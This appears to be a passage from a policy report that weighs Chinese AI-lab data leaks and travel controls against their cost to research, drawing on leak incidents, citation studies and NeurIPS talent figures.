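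In February 2024 someone posted more than 500 internal documents from i-Soon, a private hacking company that worked for the police, the intelligence services and the military. They included contracts, product descriptions and staff chats. Two employees told the Associated Press that the company and the police were investigating the leak. The leaker's identity isn't public. Much of the staff chat concerned low pay, and the person who posted the files added complaints about the company. An angry employee is therefore a plausible suspect, though an outside hacker could have written those complaints as cover.

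The September 2025 leak from Geedge Networks is a closer parallel to a leak of an AI lab's secrets. Geedge sells internet-censorship systems and works with a laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. More than 500 gigabytes of source code, work logs and internal messages from the two became public. A competitor could learn from these files how the engineers built their products and what went wrong. No public account reliably explains how they got out.

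A state computing centre may have suffered a far larger theft. CNN reported in April 2026 that a seller calling itself FlamingChina was offering over 10 petabytes of data from the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin. The centre serves more than 6,000 clients, including defence organizations. Specialists who looked at samples thought they were probably genuine, but neither the centre nor the government has confirmed a breach. The seller reportedly claimed to have entered through a remote-access connection and copied the data over about six months.

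The claimed size deserves some doubt, because taking ten petabytes in six months would require an average of more than 600 megabytes per second. Either the centre failed to notice this, or the seller exaggerated. Even a small fraction of the claimed amount would be serious, and it would illustrate a danger of centralization, since one break-in could expose thousands of organizations that had put their work in the same place.

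| Incident | Who held the data | Cause | Main Chinese rules that apply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shanghai police records, 2022 | State body, using a private cloud service | Page without a password | Data security |
| i-Soon documents, 2024 | Private contractor to the state | Unknown, possibly an insider | Data security, probably state secrets |
| ByteDance sabotage, 2024 | Private company | Intern with access | Data security, criminal law |
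| DeepSeek database, 2025 | Private company | Database without a password | Data security |
| Geedge files, 2025 | Private contractor and a state institute | Unknown | Data security, possibly state secrets |
| Tianjin supercomputing centre, 2026 (unconfirmed) | State body | Reportedly a remote-access connection | Data security |
| Requests relayed to Claude, 2026 | Private companies | The companies' own decision | Data security, including rules on sending data abroad |

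Chinese law already covered all of these failures in some way. In the incidents whose cause is known, companies and agencies didn't follow the rules or followed them badly. Checking that databases have passwords would probably help more than new prohibitions.

The known leaks don't show that state bodies are safer than private firms. The police lost far more personal information than DeepSeek is known to have exposed, through almost the same mistake. This is hardly a fair comparison, since a police force holds more data and attracts different attackers. But anyone who expects the state to improve a lab's security has to explain why it left its own records open for more than a year.

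The travel and family rules are meant to prevent emigration and recruitment abroad, and none of the seven incidents is known to have involved either. Five of the incidents also happened before early 2026, when officials began requiring travel approval at private AI firms. The incidents therefore show that much of the known damage had other causes, but not that travel controls fail to prevent emigration or recruitment.

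### Looking for a stolen model

The Claude relays exposed users' data and one company's plans, but no model weights. The i-Soon files came from a maker of hacking tools, and the Geedge files came from a maker of censorship tools. No prosecutor, company or government has publicly described the theft of an unreleased model from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or another leading Chinese lab.

Chinese officials sometimes publicly accuse foreigners of stealing secrets. In December 2024 the national computer-emergency centre accused American intelligence of attacking a materials research institute and an energy technology company to steal trade secrets. In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security said the American National Security Agency had broken into the centre that keeps China's official time, starting in 2022 by exploiting flaws in employees' phones. Neither accusation concerned an AI lab.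 If the second is accurate, a foreign agency could reach the employees without their having to travel.

In July 2025 an anonymous group alleged that Huawei had built one of its Pangu models from one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. Huawei denied it. Even if the allegation was true, Huawei could have downloaded the Qwen weights, so the dispute was about credit and licensing rather than a leak. The American companies that the Ministry of Commerce says have distilled Chinese models could also have downloaded open weights.

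Independent specialists have not publicly tested how well Chinese labs guard their model weights. Wiz and NowSecure examined systems that anyone could reach from outside. The American testing centre CAISI evaluates how Chinese models behave, including how easily an attacker can manipulate them, but those evaluations don't measure who can copy the models. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, gave Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai grades in the D range in its December 2025 AI Safety Index. The grades cover many subjects, and the reviewers relied on public documents and company answers and did not inspect servers.

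These assessments justify some suspicion about DeepSeek as it was in early 2025, when it was a small company that had become world-famous within days and made beginners' mistakes with user data. They are much weaker evidence about DeepSeek in late 2026, after nearly two years of attention and a great deal of new money. There is even less evidence about the other companies.

### Why a quiet record proves little

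Thefts can go unnoticed, so the absence of known thefts is only weak evidence that none happened. As an invented example, suppose a Chinese lab has suffered either no thefts of its secrets or ten, each with a 5% chance of becoming public. The chance that outsiders hear of no thefts is 100% in the first case and about 60% in the second (0.95 to the power of 10). Someone who initially thought the two cases equally likely should, after hearing of no thefts, raise their estimate of the chance that there were none from 50% to only about 63%.

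If half of all thefts became public, the absence of reported thefts would be strong evidence that few had occurred, because the chance of hearing nothing about ten thefts would be about one in a thousand. The strength of this evidence depends almost entirely on the share of thefts that become public, which is probably low in China. After news of the 2022 Shanghai police leak spread, censors removed discussion of it from social media, and the government never publicly confirmed it. Officials reveal foreign attacks when they want to accuse Washington. A lab that reports an intrusion to the CAC, as the rules often require, doesn't have to tell the public.

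The known cases are also a skewed sample. Sellers advertise databases, activists publish documents that embarrass the government, and security companies look for exposed systems that will get them publicity. An intelligence service that copied a training recipe would not publicize it. Open databases may therefore look more common, and espionage rarer, than they are.

Comparing known leaks doesn't show whether China or the United States protects AI secrets better. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI secrets to benefit China. The case is public because prosecutors brought it in open court. American companies also hide breaches. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023, and the public learned of it only in July 2024, from The New York Times. A longer list of known American thefts could reflect worse security,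 more attacks on the leading labs, or more reporters and open trials.

A better comparison would need two groups of similar Chinese labs, one under the controls and one not, with the same chance of detecting theft in each. No such groups exist. The data rules apply to every lab, and officials haven't published which employees need permission to travel. Comparing the years before and after 2026 doesn't work well either. Chinese models became much more valuable to thieves over the same period, so thefts could rise even if the controls stopped half the attempts.

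### Signs that the controls work

The known cases so far suggest that China's data-security rules aren't working well. If they were, Chinese inspectors would find most dangerous mistakes before foreigners did, and the same simple mistakes would become rarer. Instead, Wiz found DeepSeek's open database, Korean officials identified its data transfers, and Anthropic described the relays. But inspectors may be catching more than these cases suggest, because a database that they found and had closed would never appear on a public list. A published count of the problems that inspectors found and companies fixed would settle much of this uncertainty without revealing any secrets.

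The CAC inquiry offers a narrower check. If it leads to a penalty and Chinese labs stop sending customers' requests to American models, the regulator will have closed a leak, though it needed Anthropic's help to find it. Anthropic would probably be the first to notice if the relays continued, but it would not see a lab that switched to a company that monitors its models less closely.

If travel controls work, fewer senior researchers from the restricted firms should move to foreign labs than in earlier years, and the drop should be larger than at comparable firms without restrictions. If the controls fail, researchers should keep moving abroad at about the old rate, perhaps by leaving earlier in their careers or not returning from an approved trip. Outsiders could track some of this emigration through the employers that researchers list on their papers, but they would learn very little about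 what researchers say in private conversations abroad.

Stolen know-how would be the hardest to spot. A foreign lab might start using a method that a Chinese lab had developed but not published. The leading American labs seldom explain how they train their models, so outsiders would rarely see this happen. If they did, they couldn't easily tell whether the method had been stolen or both labs had discovered it separately.

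## What do the controls cost research?

Because of China's travel controls, its AI labs are probably losing some foreign contacts now and will probably lose some talent later. Both losses are hard to measure because most data on AI researchers' careers end before early 2026, when officials began requiring travel approval at private firms. The best estimates of how lost contact affects research come from two older events: the cancellation of a political-science conference because of a hurricane in 2012, and the split in world science after 1914.

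### Missed conferences

At a conference, a researcher hears what other labs are trying, gets criticism of unfinished work and meets people she might later work with. She misses this if officials refuse her trip, approve it too late, or make applying so tedious that she doesn't try. News reports on the restrictions give no refusal rate, so outsiders can't count the missed trips, but they can estimate the value of attending one conference.

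In August 2012, the American Political Science Association cancelled its annual meeting less than 48 hours before the start because Hurricane Isaac was approaching. The programme was already complete, so the economists de Leon and McQuillin (2020), in *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*, could identify the papers that would have been presented. They compared these with papers from the association's 2009–2011 meetings. To account for anything that affected all political-science papers in 2012, they made the same comparison for a similar conference that was held in all of those years. Their data covered 29,142 papers.

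The economists estimated the cancellation's effect as the fall in citations to papers from the cancelled meeting, beyond any change for papers from the other conference. Within four years, 14.5% of the cancelled meeting's papers had been cited at least once, a share that the cancellation had lowered by an estimated 5.7 percentage points. Holding the meeting would therefore have raised a paper's chance of being cited by about 39% (5.7 / 14.5). The result is less firm in some versions of the analysis. For instance, the economists found no significant effect after four years on a paper's chance of reaching five citations.

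In related work on the same cancellation, they and a co-author found that participants became 16% less likely to later write a paper with another participant. New partnerships also formed more often within existing circles. But participants didn't produce fewer papers, even after adjusting for quality, so the cancellation seems to have affected whom they worked with more than how much they wrote.

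The citation effect is probably smaller in AI, where researchers often post papers and code online before a conference. Only 27% of the political scientists' papers appeared in Google Scholar two years after the 2012 meetings. About 71% of those papers had a single author, whereas a large AI lab can send a co-author whom officials haven't restricted.

De Leon and McQuillin also found that authors with little or moderate experience gained most clearly from the meeting, apparently because it helped them improve their papers. Established authors seemed to gain mainly attention from others in the same session. China restricts people it considers strategically important, who are mostly established, so their losses of this kind may be modest. The effect on partnerships probably applies better to AI, since people don't meet by reading the same preprint. However, engineers at commercial labs may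 not be free to write papers with foreigners even without the controls.

### A much larger break in contact

The First World War cut scientists off from each other far more thoroughly than a cancelled conference does. Journals from the enemy side arrived very late, and international conferences stopped or admitted only one side. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted colleagues from Germany and its former allies. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) measures the effects in 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930. The share of citations to recent work from the other side fell by about 85% relative to citations to research from home. Citations to the other side's prewar work did not fall disproportionately, so most scientists probably left out the new work because they hadn't seen it, not because they refused to cite an enemy.

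The economists measured the effect on output by comparing scientists who had relied on leading research from the other side, such as American biochemists, with scientists who had relied on research from home, such as American biologists. After 1914, the biochemists' output of papers in top journals fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. The losses were at least twice as large for scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research as for those who had relied on the top 3%. The most productive scientists also lost much more output than the rest. The results held when the economists excluded chemists, many of whom had gone into weapons work.

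Requiring approval for travel is very unlikely to reduce Chinese AI research by close to 30%. In 1914 foreign papers stopped arriving, but an engineer in Hangzhou who can't leave China can still read a foreign preprint the day it appears and run the code that evening. For AI, the estimate is best treated as an upper limit, which losses would approach only if contact with foreign research ended almost completely.

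But the finding about the most productive scientists is worrying for China, because its restrictions target people whose work is important. Iaria and colleagues also argue that the main difficulty in accessing frontier knowledge today is finding it among the millions of papers published each year. Talking to colleagues elsewhere helps with this, for instance when one mentions over lunch that a celebrated method didn't work for them.

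Much of what the leading American labs know isn't in papers. Talking to people is one of the few legal ways to learn it, although employees of those labs have also promised to keep secrets. Chinese labs are a few months behind, so they probably have more to learn from such conversations than to give away. A permit system that prevents these conversations protects Chinese know-how but also keeps foreign know-how out.

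### Where top researchers work

The other costs depend on where researchers choose to live. The best long-running data come from the NeurIPS conference. For each accepted paper, analysts record where the authors took their first degree, as a rough guide to origin, and where they work now. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, covers more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at the 2025 conference. The table takes its 2019 figures from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) and its 2022 and 2025 figures from *Who’s Ahead*.

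| NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Took their first degree in China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Were at US institutions | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Were at Chinese institutions | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Share of China-educated authors who were at Chinese institutions | 37% | 57% | 69% |

The share of China-educated authors working in China rose by 20 points between 2019 and 2022, and by another 12 by 2025. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* describes the 2025 share as more than double that of 2019, which implies a slightly lower 2019 share. Either way, the rise came before the approval requirement of early 2026, so supporters can't credit the controls for it. A further rise in the next few years would not by itself show that the controls worked.

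The Carnegie Endowment also gives a ratio of 30 to 1 for the balance of talent between the two countries. In 2025, 30 authors with Chinese first degrees worked in the United States for every author with an American first degree who worked in China. The ratio counts where people work after moves made over many years, so it doesn't measure how many researchers leave or enter China each year.

The ratio of China-educated authors working in the United States to American-educated authors working in China was 46 to 1 in 2022 and 30 to 1 in 2025, but the fall is weak evidence of a change. The published shares imply that roughly 1,800 China-educated authors in the 2025 sample worked outside China. Even if all of them were in the United States, there would be only about 60 American-educated authors in China. A few dozen people changing jobs could therefore move the ratio a lot, and the 2022 sample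 was much smaller.

Carnegie's analysts think more Chinese researchers are staying in China because its AI industry has more jobs and American visa rules have become stricter. RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, lists shorter visas for science and engineering students, more rejections, and a US$100,000 fee for new H-1B work visa applications. These obstacles keep people in China whether or not Beijing restricts them.

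American visa rules affect only people who want to go to the United States, mostly students and junior staff. Chinese travel approval affects senior staff at selected firms, wherever they want to go. If senior staff from Alibaba and DeepSeek stopped moving to Singapore and London while students kept going there, the Chinese controls would be a more likely cause than American visa policy.

Li, a researcher at the Singapore institute RSIS, expects students and mid-career engineers to become less mobile, while elites may still have the resources to cross borders. This prediction appears in ChinaTechNews' *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), which carries an extract from a story by the broadcaster CNA. It fits US visa policy, but China's controls apply to the elites, so the two governments together could end up restricting nearly everyone.

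### Leaving before the controls apply

A young researcher who expects to become important has a reason to leave China before officials notice her. She might leave even if she prefers to work there. Suppose, for example, that she values the next few years at a lab in Hangzhou at 100 points and the same years in London at 90. She also thinks there is a 30% chance that she will later want to change countries, and that the move would then be worth another 50 points, or 15 on average. If she can move freely, Hangzhou is worth 115 to her and London 105, so she stays. If success in Hangzhou would mean losing the right to leave, Hangzhou is worth only 100, so she goes to London.

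The effect should be strongest among the most ambitious, who are most likely to end up on the list. Their departure does little harm to security, because they leave before they know any secrets, but China loses the work they would have done over the following decades.

Bloomberg and heise both expect some specialists to leave China earlier because of the controls, but neither describes anyone who has done so. Young researchers also need another country to admit them, so strict American visa rules reduce China's loss of talent.

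### Chinese researchers who stay abroad

A Chinese researcher in California who is thinking of going home now has to consider whether she could leave again. If she came back to lead a lab, she would be an obvious candidate for restrictions. If her husband worked in America and her children went to school there, the family rule could matter more to her than limits on her own travel. Yen, writing for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, warns ambitious scientists that "returning to China can mean losing the freedom to leave".

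Few established researchers were returning to China even before the controls. Sheehan and Zhuang followed up on the 100 China-educated researchers in the 2019 sample who were at American institutions at the time. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and 3 had gone elsewhere.

The ten who went to China included two founders of start-ups, two leaders at large technology companies and five professors at top universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and started Moonshot in 2023. With so few returnees, the harm from deterring one is very uncertain. Losing a typical returnee would make little difference to Chinese AI, but without Yang, China might not have the company that now makes its strongest open-weight model.

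So far there is no sign that the number of Chinese researchers returning home has collapsed. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) reported in September that more were going back, a trend that had been speeding up since the 2010s. The article covers academics in general, though, and a biology professor has less reason than an AI founder to fear travel restrictions. In KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, a doctoral student at the University of Texas estimated that 30% of the AI researchers around them go back to China. That is much higher than 10%, but it is one person's impression and may mostly concern recent graduates.

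Hostility in the United States could also hide the controls' deterrent effect on researchers considering a return to China. Sheehan and Zhuang cite a 2021 survey in which 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the American government had racially profiled them. If hostility in America pushes 200 people toward China but the controls deter 50 of them, returns still rise by 150, and the number of returnees alone would not reveal that 50 others had been deterred.

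### Foreign recruits and new companies

China has few foreign AI researchers to lose. In the 2025 NeurIPS sample, 57% of authors took their first degree in China and 69% of that group worked there, making up about 39% of all authors. Chinese institutions employed 41% of all authors, so only a few per cent of their researchers had taken their first degree abroad, and some of those were probably Chinese citizens who had studied overseas.

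The reported travel restrictions apply to Chinese citizens, according to InternetUA. A Canadian who joined Alibaba would presumably not need approval to fly home, but some of her colleagues couldn't easily visit a partner lab with her. She might also wonder whether officials would later extend the rules to foreigners. These worries could keep a few foreign researchers away, though language, pay and family probably matter more to most.

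Money can still attract people. Yen cites Charles Lieber, a scientist who was sentenced by an American court for concealing his connection to a Chinese talent programme. Lieber is now rebuilding his work in Shenzhen with resources he didn't have at Harvard. KrASIA reports that Yao Shunyu, a Chinese citizen, left OpenAI and became chief AI scientist at Tencent. Yen's statement that no high-profile moves from Western to Chinese AI companies have been publicly reported is therefore mistaken if it includes Chinese citizens.

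Moving to Singapore after starting in China didn't save Manus's sale, so founders may conclude that they should start abroad. A founder who wants foreign investors, and perhaps a foreign buyer, could avoid much of this risk by hiring her first engineer in Singapore. China would then lose the jobs, the taxes and the experience that staff gain at a young company.

Kam (2026), in *Global China, China-Shedding and Southeast Asia’s Regulatory Challenge*, sees an opportunity for Southeast Asia, and Singapore in particular, to attract AI firms and investment this way, though with risks. In her view, the Manus case shows Beijing how difficult it is to regulate people and technology once they are offshore. That difficulty gives officials a reason to act earlier, which gives founders a reason to leave earlier. But founders also have good reasons to stay, since Chinese engineers cost less than those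 in Singapore and Chinese buyers roughly matched Meta's price for Manus.

### Burdens on families

The family rule burdens people who may have nothing to do with AI. A restricted executive's wife might need permission for a business trip to Seoul. Their daughter might have to tell a foreign university that she can't confirm her place until an agency answers. Such delays can do damage even if officials eventually approve every application, because employers and universities have deadlines.

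The rule probably covers few households so far, but researchers who aren't on the list can also react to it. A researcher who would accept limits on her own travel for an important job might refuse them for her children. She might then decline a promotion or move to a less sensitive field, a loss to research that talent surveys are unlikely to connect with a travel rule.

### The case that the costs are small

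China's AI industry depends much less on foreign training than it once did. In April 2025, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution counted 223 researchers on DeepSeek's first five main papers. Their June 2026 update adds two papers and brings the number to 356. Of the 271 whose careers they could trace, 145 (53.5%) had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions, compared with 55.2% a year earlier.

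The share is lower in DeepSeek's core team, where only ten of the 31 people who appear on all seven papers are known to have spent their whole careers in China. The 80 authors in the larger group who had been at an American institution were the most accomplished, averaging 4,108 citations. DeepSeek shows that a Chinese lab can find most of its staff at home, but foreign experience still seems common among its best-known researchers.

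The study also found that 70.3% of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. This figure is far too high to use as a return rate for Chinese researchers. The study drew its sample from people who worked on a Chinese company's papers, which excluded most of those who stayed in America.

More of the world's leading researchers now work near one another in China. Peking University topped the Carnegie Endowment's ranking of institutions for AI talent in 2025, a position Google held in 2022. City AM reported that nine of the ten most common undergraduate universities among authors were Chinese. An engineer in Beijing who can't fly to a conference can still meet many excellent colleagues in the city.

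Keeping senior staff may also directly help Chinese research. The studies that de Leon and McQuillin review generally find that very productive academics raise the output of their collaborators and students. If a leading researcher stays in Hangzhou because she can't leave, her colleagues and the graduates she trains may benefit, although she may give them less of her time than someone who chose to stay.

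The size of this benefit depends on how many restricted people would otherwise have left. Of the 100 researchers Sheehan and Zhuang followed, 13 left American institutions in about six years, or roughly 2.3% a year. If senior researchers in China would leave at the same rate, an approval requirement covering 500 of them would keep about 11 or 12 a year in the country. Almost 490 others would have to ask permission for trips they would have returned from anyway. The true rate could well be higher because American labs pay so much, but most people under such a rule usually wouldn't have left without it.

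### What strong models can show

Chinese labs have released strong models since the first travel warnings in early 2025, which is good evidence against large, immediate harm to research. If the approval requirement had slowed Moonshot's progress by 30% from January to early November 2026, the company would have lost about three months. Raschka's index instead shows it gaining about a month on the American frontier between two releases. Without the requirement, Moonshot might have caught up, but that seems unlikely for a company short of advanced chips.

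A small slowdown would not be visible in such figures. A 5% slowdown over a year comes to about 18 days, which is less than the difference between those two releases. Better chips, more money, a lucky training run or the distillation of an American model could easily hide it. The right comparison is with the models the same labs would have built without the controls, and nobody can observe those.

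Recent models also depend heavily on decisions that people made years ago. DeepSeek published its V4 model in April 2026, only months after the approval requirement began, and most of the people who built it had presumably chosen their careers and employers before then. A student who decides in 2026 to stay in California might not have founded a Chinese company until the 2030s. Papers from the 2026 NeurIPS conference will be the first sample of authors from after the requirement began, but most of those authors will have chosen where to work before they heard of it.
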